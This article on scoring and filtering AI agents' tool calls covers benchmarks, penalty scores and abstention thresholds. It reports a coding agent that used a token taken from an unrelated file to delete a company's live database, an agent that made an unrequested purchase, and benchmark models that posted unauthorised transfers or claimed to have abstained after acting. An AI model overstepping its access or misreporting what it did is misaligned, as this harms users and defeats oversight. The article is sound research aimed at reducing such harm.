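# Abstaining from harmful tool calls: scoring wrong actions by their cost and filtering uncertain calls

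## Tool calls, how they go wrong, and what abstaining means

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools and reading the results. The tools are ordinary software, such as a database search or a payment service. To use one, the model writes a tool call (a "function call" in many papers), which names the tool and gives values for its arguments in a structured format that other software then runs. A wrong tool call can move money or delete data before anyone has read it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually has no effect until a person believes it.

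One defence is to abstain, which means not running a call that may be wrong, and saying so. The usual tests score a wrong call and a withheld call the same, so agents have little reason to abstain. *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that subtracts points for wrong calls, and a filter that checks a proposed call before it runs and either allows or withholds it. The filter is separate from the language model, which is left unchanged. Any such filter must distinguish doubtful calls from sound ones, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model's own uncertainty does this.

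### From request to execution

Customer service is a convenient place to watch an agent work, because the tools are few and the damage is easy to price. It is also realistic. Amazon's cloud division has added refund processing to its customer-service agents, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Suppose a shop runs a simpler agent with three tools:

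```
look_up_order(order_id: text)
issue_refund(order_id: text, amount: number)
delete_account(customer_id: text)
```

Each line gives a tool's name, its parameters and each parameter's type. A real definition also has a sentence or two on what the tool is for. The software around the model puts the whole list into the model's context, the text it reads before writing anything. Ye and colleagues call this the most common way to give a language model tools, and most open and closed models implement it in much the same way.

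A customer writes that the kettle in order 5512 arrived cracked and that she wants her $40 back. The model writes `look_up_order(order_id="5512")`. So far this is only text. A parser, a conventional program with no AI in it, reads the text and works out which function it names and which values it supplies. The software runs the function and adds the result to the model's context: one kettle, $40, delivered on Tuesday. The model then writes `issue_refund(order_id="5512", amount=40.00)`, the parser reads the call, the software runs it, and the money leaves the shop's account. The model writes a reply to the customer only after the money has left.

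Some calls fail harmlessly at the parser because they are not valid code. Ye and colleagues left these out of their tests, reasoning that a call that never executes cannot cause an irreversible outcome. Such calls made up 3.4% of outputs on their largest set of answerable requests, averaged over eight models. The calls to worry about are well formed, because a parser checks only grammar. It accepts `issue_refund(order_id="5521", amount=40.00)` even when order 5521 belongs to someone else.

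The filter acts after the model has written the call and before the software runs it. In the design of Broecker and colleagues, it replaces a doubtful call with the words "I don't know". A check on the agent's final message to the customer would come too late, since the refund would already have gone out. Because the filter acts on the model's output, the shop can add it without retraining the model.

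### Four ways to get a call wrong

A call is wrong if it uses the wrong tool or the wrong arguments, or if the agent should not have made a call. The shop's agent can make all three mistakes.

The first kind of error is calling the wrong tool. For example, a customer who was charged twice asks the shop to "remove the extra charge from my account". She wants a refund, but the model, perhaps misled by the words "remove" and "account", writes a call to `delete_account`.

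A wrong argument value is harder to notice. For example, a call might have the right tool and order number but an amount of 400 instead of 40. The transposed digits in order 5521 are the same kind of mistake.

Sometimes none of the available tools can do what the user asks, and the correct response then contains no call. For example, a customer might ask the shop to send her parcel to a new address, which none of the three tools can do. If the agent refunds the order so that she can buy the item again, that call is wrong even if every value in it is accurate.

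In the last kind of error, the model invents a detail. For example, a customer with several past orders writes, "I'd like a refund for the headphones, they broke," but gives no order number. `issue_refund` requires one, so the model makes up something that looks like an order number.

Ye and colleagues give a real example of a related fault. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, had to answer a request that needed several calls, some of them about sculptures by Rodin. It added the argument `year=1882` to the last call, about *The Kiss*, although the reference answer has no year. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark of 109 conversations, measures such errors separately as "parameter hallucination". It uses a second language model to read the conversation and the call and list any arguments the first model made up. Comparing the call with a reference answer would show that a value is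 wrong but not where it came from. The origin affects how to fix the error, since a missing order number requires asking the customer, while an amount of 400 in place of 40 only requires checking the order again.

### Which mistakes do damage

`look_up_order` is a read-only call. With the wrong order number, it returns a stranger's order, which is a privacy problem and may mislead the model at its next step, but it doesn't change any of the shop's records. `issue_refund` and `delete_account` are state-changing calls, which means they alter something in the world. Filtering matters most for these, though a bad lookup can also cause harm because the refund that follows may be based on it.

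Wrong calls also differ from unnecessary ones. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask whether the model needed help, whether the tool improved the answer, and whether the improvement was worth the cost of the call. They gave seven models the same 500 questions about named entities twice, once with no tool and once with a required web search. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 150 of the questions well without help, but searching made its answers to 48 of those worse. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching and 0.86 when it searched every time; searching only where it helped would have raised the score to 0.94. Unnecessary calls can therefore do harm through noisy results, as well as through delay and fees. But these searches use the right tool with a sensible query and leave the world unchanged, and the remedy is better judgement about when help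 is needed. The distinction mostly disappears for calls that change state, because issuing a refund that nobody needed is itself a wrong action.

Abstention, as Broecker and Ye and their colleagues study it, is for honest mistakes, where the customer wants something legitimate and the agent gets it wrong. A thief, by contrast, may ask the agent to refund someone else's order, or may plant instructions in a product review that the agent will read. The model can carry out such a request with the right tool, the right values and high confidence, so measuring its uncertainty does little to detect the problem. Identity checks and training models to refuse harmful requests address these malicious cases.

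### What counts as abstaining

In the example of the customer with the broken headphones, the model has written a refund call with an invented order number. Abstaining requires both that the software not run the call and that the agent tell the customer no refund has gone through because it could not determine which order she meant.

If the agent had asked her for the order number, it would also have withheld the call, but the task would have continued, with a decent chance of ending in the right refund. Researchers have begun to score this choice separately. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark, When2Call, that tests whether a model can choose among calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and using no tool. Handing the task to a member of staff is different again, because that person then makes the decision and may run the same call after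 looking at the order.

Stopping silently protects the shop's money but harms the customer, who believes that her refund is on the way and finds out weeks later that it is not. Apologizing after the call has run is not abstention. Choosing among the acceptable responses to a withheld call is a separate design decision, which depends mostly on who has the missing information.

### Two incidents

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post was trying out Operator, an OpenAI agent that carries out tasks on websites. He gave it his address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator bought the eggs for $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such failures. Operator clicks through web pages, while the shop's agent calls functions by name, but clicking a button that places an order is still a state-changing call.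 Fowler's request required only reading. OpenAI told the Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and had fallen short of its safeguards, which should have made it ask for confirmation before a purchase.

The second case did far more damage. PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies, and on 24 April 2026 it was using a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in a test environment. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* recounts that the agent hit a problem with its login credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. The volume held the company's live database. The rental companies lost reservations, and some could not find the records of people who had come to pick up their cars.

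*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Abdelwahab, gives the company's account. The destructive call was a single web request that named the operation `volumeDelete` and the identifier of a volume. The token was valid, so Railway's system treated the request like one from any customer's script and ran it immediately, with no way to undo it. The founder of PocketOS reported that the backups were gone too, but according to Abdelwahab they only appeared to be unavailable, and Railway recovered the data. Railway then changed its system so that every deletion waits 48 hours before it becomes final.

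The same call with the same argument was a disaster in April but would be a nuisance now, after that repair. The harm a wrong call does depends on the system that receives it, so a filter cannot determine the harm from the text of the call alone, and someone has to supply that information.

When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent's reply included the words "I guessed instead of verifying." This is weak evidence that a filter could have detected uncertainty when the model wrote the call, because the model produced the explanation after seeing the damage. Live Science points out that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far.

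### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

Most figures on tool-call errors come from collections of test requests, since companies seldom publish their agents' mistakes. Broecker and Ye and their colleagues both build on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe it as the de facto standard for evaluating function calls. Each item in the categories below has a user's question and a list of functions with their definitions, and the answerable items also have the expected call or calls. In one sample item, printed in Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a user describes a game of chance and the model has to call `calc_binomial_probability` with the right parameters.

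Ye and colleagues use five of BFCL's categories. The counts are theirs, and the figure for Simple covers only its Python part.

| Category | Functions on offer | Correct output | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | One | One call | 400 |
| Multiple | Several | One call to the right function | 200 |
| Parallel | One | Several calls to it | 200 |
| Parallel Multiple | Several, some of no use | Several calls | 200 |
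| Irrelevance | One, which does not fit the request | No call | 240 |

BFCL marks an answer by its structure rather than its exact text. A program turns the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, which *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) explains as a map of the code's elements that leaves out punctuation and spacing. For the shop's refund, the tree has the function's name at the top and the parameters with their values below it. The program then checks this tree against the expected call. `issue_refund(amount=40.00, order_id='5512')` passes even if the reference lists the order number first and uses double quotation marks, whereas a plain comparison of the two strings would fail it. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) notes that the check tolerates reordered arguments and varied formatting but enforces types strictly, so an amount of `"forty"` fails. When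 a request needs several calls, every call must be correct to earn any credit, so two correct refunds out of three score zero.

The method takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time, which *Notation Matters* (2026) cites as its advantage over asking another language model to judge. It cannot work for Irrelevance, where there is no expected call to compare with, so the check there is whether the output contains any call. A model may explain why no function applies or simply respond without calling one, according to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a language model tested on BFCL. A clear abstention and a silent stop therefore get the same score. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) warns that a model that fails to respond may do well in this category by accident, and Ye and colleagues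 add that a model that always refuses would get a perfect score.

The five categories cover the shop's four mistakes unevenly. A wrong argument can occur in any of the answerable categories, picking the wrong tool is mainly a risk in Multiple and Parallel Multiple, and Irrelevance covers the case where no tool fits. The missing order number has no real counterpart, because the available functions suffice for every request in the four answerable categories. A model can still add an argument that nobody asked for, as Qwen did with its year, but it seldom has to choose between inventing a value and abstaining. Later versions of BFCL come closer to testing that choice, with multi-turn conversations in which a function or a parameter is missing. Their marking is also stricter. After each turn, the program checks both the model's response and the state of a simulated system, such as a set of files,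 and one failed turn fails the whole item. All failed items count the same, whether the wrong call listed the files or deleted them.

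## Why accuracy rewards a confident wrong call

On BFCL's answerable requests, a model that makes no call scores zero, the same as a model that refunds the wrong customer's order. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by always calling, however doubtful the call is. Most of the dispute over this argument is about whether its premises hold for real tests and real models.

### The argument in numbers

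Take a request that some call would satisfy. A right call scores 1, a wrong call scores 0, and abstaining scores 0. Let *p* be the chance that the model's best candidate call is right. Averaged over many such requests, the scores are:

```
calling:     p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
abstaining:  0
```

A probability cannot be negative, so calling never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better whenever *p* is above zero, however small. Suppose the shop's agent invents an order number for the broken headphones, and one invented number in a thousand is right. Over a thousand such requests, the agent earns one point, while an agent that always abstains earns none. The other 999 calls lose no points, even if some of them refunded other people's orders.

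Two premises carry the weight here. Abstaining has to score 0, and the score has to influence how models turn out.

### The original version, about answering questions

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) made this argument about factual questions in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare language models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank, so it makes sense to guess. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date would be right about once in 365 tries, so guessing still scores higher on average than "I don't know", which scores zero.

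Their formal result holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Assume that the list of plausible answers is finite and that the marker accepts at least one of them. The answers' probabilities of being right then add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero. Giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores 0. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so adding a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining.

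The other half of the paper explains why models guess wrong. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has had only that training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. An order number in a shop's database is a more extreme case, since it probably appears in no training text. Unless the model gets the number from the conversation or a lookup, it is guessing.

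Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show this effect in two OpenAI models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a follow-up published in *Nature*, they gave both models the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

Accuracy ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. The researchers then reran the test with a line in the prompt explaining that only correct answers earned credit, so the model should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and scored 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its earlier deficit had come mainly from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

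The same paper tests something close to a filter. A model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. This reduced wrong answers for all four models tested, but it also reduced their accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, 49% to 42% for GPT-5, 49% to 36% for Grok 4 and 37% to 34% for Claude Opus 4.5. A team choosing between the two versions by accuracy would reject the safer one. A filter on tool calls has the same problem on answerable requests. It can't raise accuracy there, because blocking a wrong call doesn't change the score, and it lowers accuracy if it blocks even one right call.

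### What later papers have said against it

Most of the criticism concerns how widely the argument applies, and nobody seems to dispute the arithmetic. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the argument is stronger for multiple-choice tests than for open answers. With four options, a model that knows nothing gets a quarter of the questions right by guessing. With an open answer, guessing helps only if the model has at least a faint idea of the answer. Tool calls fall between the two. Choosing among the shop's three tools is a multiple-choice question, so a blind guess is right a third of the time. An order number is an open answer, so the gain from guessing is tiny, though never quite zero.

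A more serious complaint is that the argument doesn't show how much of the behaviour comes from incentives. Kalai and colleagues say models make up answers because they lack the fact and because the marking rewards them for answering anyway. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that their analysis does not separate these two causes empirically. It presents its own experiments as a complement to the theory, not a correction. The gap matters for tool calls because better marking would do little for an agent that cannot tell its bad calls from its good ones.

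The 2025 paper also acknowledges that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how bad each error is. This simplification matters little for questions about birthdays, but it leaves out most of what a shop cares about when its agent can both look up an order and delete an account.

### When making no call earns the point

The proof above assumes that abstaining always scores 0, so it doesn't cover BFCL's Irrelevance category, where making no call scores 1.

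The sum therefore needs another term, *q*, the chance that the marking expects no call. Making no call earns *q* on average and calling still earns *p*, so a model scores higher on average by holding back whenever *q* is larger than *p*. Irrelevance items make up about 19% of the requests that Ye and colleagues used, so a model that never held back would lose points on them.

Irrelevance rewards only a narrow kind of restraint, however. The quantity *q* stands for doubt about whether any tool fits. In the broken headphones example, *q* is close to zero because the customer wants a refund and `issue_refund` issues refunds. But the model doesn't have the order number, so its call is probably wrong, and calling still scores at least as well as abstaining. A model could learn from Irrelevance to notice when its tools don't fit without learning to withhold a call whose arguments it has made up.

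### Whether the score reaches the model

A leaderboard matters only if a developer trains a model on the score or uses it to decide which version to keep. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* usefully distinguishes these two routes.

Accuracy scoring influences models more directly through training. Developers use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a test and sometimes also as a source of training rewards. Any reply without the correct number earns zero reward, so training never reinforces declining to answer. *AbstentionBench*, a benchmark of unanswerable questions, provides some evidence that this affects behaviour. It found that fine-tuning models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average.

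The evidence for selection is more circumstantial. Kalai and colleagues write that developers in effect optimise scores throughout a model's development, including when they choose data and algorithms. They looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade answers strictly as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains factual errors. Google and OpenAI publish their models' results on several of the ten. This shows that companies care about the scores, but the argument also depends on companies dropping more cautious versions of a model because they scored lower, and there is no evidence here that any company did. None of the ten benchmarks tests function calling. The closest is SWE-bench, where a model writes a software patch that either passes the tests or fails them.

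Overconfidence also has causes other than benchmarks. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) accepts that training optimises what developers measure, but it also reports that models tuned for conversation are much more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. An agent's proposed call is always its own output, so this bias would apply to it even if the scoring changed.

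### Repeating the task

One response to unreliable agents is to run each task several times and give credit only if every run succeeds. The best-known version comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent talks to a customer simulated by a second language model, and can read and change a database of orders or flight bookings. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the database matches the one state that counts as correct and that the agent told the customer any facts the task requires. The run scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

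Their measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that *k* independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. With *n* attempts at a task and *c* successes among them, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in six attempts out of eight, its score on that task is 75% for *k* = 1, 54% for *k* = 2 and 21% for *k* = 4. Programmers often use the opposite measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works. For the same agent it is 96% at *k* = 2. That is a reasonable way to score code, because tests can pick out the attempt that worked, but a shop cannot issue a refund several times and keep the best one.

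GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt and on about 25% in all eight attempts (*k* = 8). If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts on about 2% of them, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. Newer models are also inconsistent. *E-Bench* (2026), which also requires exact changes to a simulated product's state, ran each task three times. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 87.6% of tasks and all three times on 58.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 83.0% and 57.6% on the same measures.

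So pass^k exposes inconsistency very well. It does nothing about errors that an agent makes every time. Three imaginary agents show the difference:

| Agent | pass^1 | pass^8 | Wrong outcomes in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 60% of tasks, always wrong on the rest | 60% | 60% | 40 |
| Always right on the same 60%, always abstains on the rest | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Right 60% of the time on every task | 60% | 1.7% | 40 |

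Pass^k heavily penalizes the erratic agent in the bottom row. But it gives the same score to the agent that is confidently wrong on two tasks in five and the one that abstains on those tasks, which is the shortcoming Broecker and colleagues object to. Guessing also remains the better policy, because a call with a one-in-three chance of being right has a 1-in-81 chance of succeeding four times in a row, while abstaining has no chance.

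Some τ-bench tasks do reward inaction. If a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the correct action is to leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returns immediately without doing anything scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. These scores were the same for every value of *k* because the agent does the same thing every time. As in Irrelevance, the weakness is that an agent can earn points by doing nothing, without recognising that it should not act.

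### Testing both sides of the decision

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark on which an agent can't score well by always acting or always abstaining. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should act in one task and abstain in the other, which differs only by a single change to the request, the tools or the state of the environment. In one example, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of privacy legislation, but the file's metadata gives the version as 2024 while the official registry gives 2025.

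An agent earns credit for a pair only if it gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts scores 0, and so does one that always refuses. An agent that acts at random with probability *a* gets both right with probability *a*(1 − *a*), which is never more than 25%.

The changes fall into eight types. Five are visible from the request and the tool descriptions: a missing parameter, an ambiguous action, conflicting constraints, unusually high stakes, or tools that cannot do the job. Three appear only after the agent has started work: a tool fails, evidence conflicts, or a new risk emerges. A program checks whether the agent ran any of the task's critical state-changing calls, and GPT-5.4 judges whether the agent's final reply amounts to abstaining. Asking a clarifying question also counts as abstaining, but stopping silently does not.

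Software generated the tasks and the environments. Three people each checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated between 94% and 98% of them well designed. A few per cent of faulty pairs would still slightly lower every model's score.

Seventeen models attempted each task once. The table gives three of them and the average.

| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should abstain | Both right |
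|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Mean of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are in a statistical tie for first place, but Gemini did better at acting than at abstaining, while Opus was the only model that did better at abstaining. The 80.6% figure may slightly overstate the models' performance, because the acting score measures whether the agent went ahead with the required actions, not how well it did the whole job.

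Inability to do the task explains little of the gap. When a model had handled the act version of a pair correctly, the median model still failed to abstain on 41% of the matching versions that called for it. Within a model, success on one version was almost unrelated to success on the other, with a correlation that averaged −0.10. When the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after that reason had already appeared in a tool result.

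The newest models in the test, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were all available by May 2026, so the 60% ceiling applies to models from that spring. *E-Bench* includes later models, such as Opus 4.8, but measures only whether they complete tasks.

### How well the results fit the incentive argument

If developers select models on scores that give nothing for abstaining, one would expect models that are good at acting and mediocre at holding back, which is roughly what the results show. The breakdown by type is also consistent with this explanation. Models did best when their tools could not do the job, getting 67% of those pairs right on average, and this is the one situation where a benchmark like BFCL already gives a point for making no call. They did worst with conflicting evidence, at 28%.

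But a missing tool may be easier to spot than a contradiction between two records, regardless of any leaderboard. The trend over time also only partly fits a simple version of the argument. Successive GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining, as expected. Claude and Gemini models went the other way, gaining 13 and 22 percentage points in abstaining, although their makers compete on the same public tests. Developers' choices about what to train for evidently matter a good deal.

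Liu and colleagues compared already trained models without varying the scoring, so their results cannot show that scoring causes the behaviour. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of one model identically, except that one loses points for wrong calls, and comparing how often each abstains.

### State-changing tasks and false claims of restraint

The models did not appear to be more careful when an action had consequences. In about half of the pairs (131), the task is to change something, for instance by sending an email or deleting a file. In the other 132, it is only to report or check something. Models abstained correctly on 58.5% of the state-changing tasks and 61.8% of the others. The judge classed 63.0% of replies to the state-changing tasks and 62.0% of replies to the others as refusals, a difference well within chance, and seven of the seventeen models refused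 less often when the action would change something. Accuracy would give an agent no reason to behave differently, since a wrong email and a wrong report each lose it one point. Given these results, a shop cannot rely on a model to be more cautious when the stakes are higher.

Some failures would do much more harm than others. Of the runs where the agent should have abstained, 59.9% were successful. In 17.8%, the agent took no critical action but never told the user that it had stopped or why, and in 19.7% it went ahead as if nothing were wrong. In the remaining 2.6% (115 runs), which are the most troubling, the agent acted and then claimed to have abstained. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in 10.1% and 8.6% of their runs on state-changing tasks. They also posted unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000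 from a bank account and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

A related fault is stopping late. *Agentic Abstention*, by Luo, Wen and Wang, distinguishes agents that stop as soon as a task is clearly impossible from those that stop only after more pointless calls. The delay wastes some time if those calls are lookups, but if they change state, it can be as bad as not stopping at all. In one of the tasks from Liu and colleagues, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

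A check on the agent's final message would miss many of these cases, because the message describes a refusal. A filter is more likely to catch them, but the cancelled flight would be hard to catch even with a filter. The customer did ask for the cancellation, and the call can name the right tool and booking. The problem arises in the next step, after the filter has checked the call.

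## Scores that charge for wrong calls

The most direct way to give an agent a reason to hold back is to take points off for wrong calls. Broecker and colleagues do this with their I Don't Know Score, or IDKS:

$$\text{IDKS} = \frac{C - I}{N}$$

*C* is the number of right calls, *I* is the number of wrong calls and *N* is the total. An abstention adds nothing to *C* or *I*. The score runs from −1, when every call is wrong, to 1, when every call is right. Over a thousand requests like the one about the broken headphones, the agent that invents order numbers beat an abstaining agent by one point on accuracy. When each wrong call loses a point, it scores 998 points lower than the abstaining agent.

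If no agent ever abstains, IDKS ranks them exactly as accuracy does, because every call is then right or wrong and the score is just twice the accuracy minus one. It does have a more useful zero, though. An agent with a negative score would have done better to make no calls at all. This happened to one of the agents that Broecker and colleagues tested, which ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Without a filter it scored −0.100 on BFCL's Java requests, equivalent to getting 45% right. (They count a request as right only if several repeated attempts are all right, which pulls such figures down.)

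### What the total includes

The paper defines *N* as "the total number of function calls", and it isn't obvious whether that total includes withheld calls. An agent that runs one safe call and withholds 99 would score a perfect 1 if *N* counts only the calls that ran, but 0.01 if *N* counts every request.

The published scores appear to be calculated over all requests, including those where the call was withheld. Three of the BFCL categories have 200 requests each, and all nine scores reported for them after filtering are whole multiples of 1/200, such as 0.725, 0.680 and 0.505. If the total had excluded withheld calls, the divisor would have been smaller than 200, and most of the scores would not have been multiples of 1/200.

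Similar arithmetic shows that at least some blocked outputs counted as neither right nor wrong in the Irrelevance category, where the correct response is to make no call. Without a filter, the Llama agent scored 0.025 on the 240 requests, which means 123 right and 117 wrong. If blocking a call counted as a right answer, every request would still be either right or wrong, so *C* − *I* would have to be even. But with the full filter the score was 0.229, or 55/240, and 55 is odd.

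So a model that declines by itself earns a point on these requests, while a filter that blocks the model's bad call earns nothing, although no call runs in either case. A filter that caught all 117 wrong calls and blocked nothing else would reach only 0.51. IDKS therefore understates the filter's benefit, since the shop avoids the same mistake either way. The difference in score has some justification, because a model that declines may explain that no tool can redirect a parcel, whereas the filter only reports doubt.

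### Four payoffs and one threshold

*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) starts with the decision whether to run a single tool call. The call is right or wrong, and the software runs it or doesn't, so there are four outcomes, each with a payoff.

| | The call is right | The call is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run it | *tp*, above 0 | *fp*, below 0 and perhaps far below |
| Withhold it | *fn*, about 0 | *tn*, about 0 |

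The abbreviations stand for true and false positives and negatives, with "positive" meaning that the call runs. If *p* is the probability that the call is right, the average payoffs are:

```
running:      p × tp + (1 − p) × fp
withholding:  p × fn + (1 − p) × tn
```

Running the call is better when the first line exceeds the second, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{tn - fp}{(tp - fn) + (tn - fp)}$$

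The numerator is the benefit of stopping a wrong call, and the other bracket is the benefit of running a right one. When the first benefit is larger, the threshold is above one half. Subramani and colleagues' score, expected tool-calling utility (ETCU), is the average utility of an agent that applies this rule to its own estimates of *p*.

Multiplying all four payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the decision. The payoff can therefore be set to 1 for making a right call and 0 for withholding one. Subramani and colleagues assume that the payoff for withholding a wrong call is also 0, since the software does nothing in either case. They acknowledge that this is slightly inaccurate. It may be easier for an agent to ask a good follow-up question when its original call was right, which would slightly raise the payoff for withholding a right call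 and so raise the threshold.

That leaves one number, the wrong-call penalty λ, equal to −*fp*. Running a call now earns *p* − (1 − *p*)λ on average, and withholding it earns 0, so the call should run only if

$$p > \tau = \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

Subramani and colleagues test three levels of risk:

| Risk | Penalty λ | Execution threshold τ |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/9 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 1 | 0.5 |
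| High | 9 | 0.9 |

With λ = 1, the average payoff equals IDKS, which is the number of right calls minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of requests. Using IDKS therefore means accepting that a call with a 51% chance of being right should run, which seems reasonable for a lookup but reckless for deleting an account.

The rule is only as good as the estimate of *p*. Calibration is necessary, but Subramani and colleagues point out that it isn't enough. If 70% of an agent's calls are right, an estimator that gives every call a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated. The agent runs every call at medium risk and none at high risk, so the estimator doesn't help it decide which calls to run.

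### Older versions of the rule

Kalai and colleagues arrive at the same threshold from the other direction. They would add a sentence to each test question telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Putting that penalty in place of λ gives a threshold of exactly *t*. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

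Some exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE. On a question with five options, deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer sets the threshold for answering at 0.2, the chance that a blind guess is right. A student who knows nothing gains nothing on average by guessing, but one who can rule out a single option should guess.

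C. K. Chow worked out the rule in papers published in 1957 and 1970, for character-recognition machines that can either name a character or reject it. Chow showed that a machine should reject a character when the probability that its best guess is right falls below a cut-off, which depends on the penalties for an error and for a rejection. If a correct reading scores 1, a rejection 0 and an error −λ, the cut-off is λ/(1 + λ). Engineers still call this the reject option. Subramani and colleagues credit a more general principle from statistics, minimum Bayes risk, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

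### Two agents and a hundred requests

Suppose the shop compares two agents on the same 100 requests, all of which can be satisfied by a call. Agent A always makes a call, getting 80 right and 20 wrong. Agent B withholds 25 calls and gets 70 right and 5 wrong. A's average score is (80 − 20λ)/100 and B's is (70 − 5λ)/100.

| Penalty λ | Threshold τ | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
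| 1/9 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 2/3 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 (IDKS) | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.00 | 0.25 |

A scores higher than B on accuracy but lower on IDKS. The IDKS order flips at λ = 2/3, where the penalty for A's fifteen extra wrong calls cancels the gain from its ten extra right ones.

Now suppose that B is A with a filter that blocks some of its calls. The filter has blocked 25 calls, of which 10 were right and 15 wrong, so 40% of the blocked calls were right. This matches the threshold of 0.4 at which the order flips, because blocking a group of calls raises the score whenever the share of right calls in the group is below τ. The filter can therefore block quite a few right calls and still raise the score. At λ = 9, it would do so even if 22 of the 25 blocked calls had been right.

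By the same test, an agent scores better than doing nothing only if the share of correct calls among those it executes is above τ. Agent A is right on 80% of its executed calls, so its score falls below zero once λ passes 4. Agent B is right on 70 of 75, or 93%, so its score stays positive until λ reaches 14.

### Charging by the task

A single request may take several calls, so some researchers score the whole task. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of 958 tasks, 610 of which lack either a necessary detail or a suitable tool. The paper defines a "hallucinated" call as one that uses an irrelevant or non-existent tool, invents or garbles an argument, or pointlessly repeats an earlier call.

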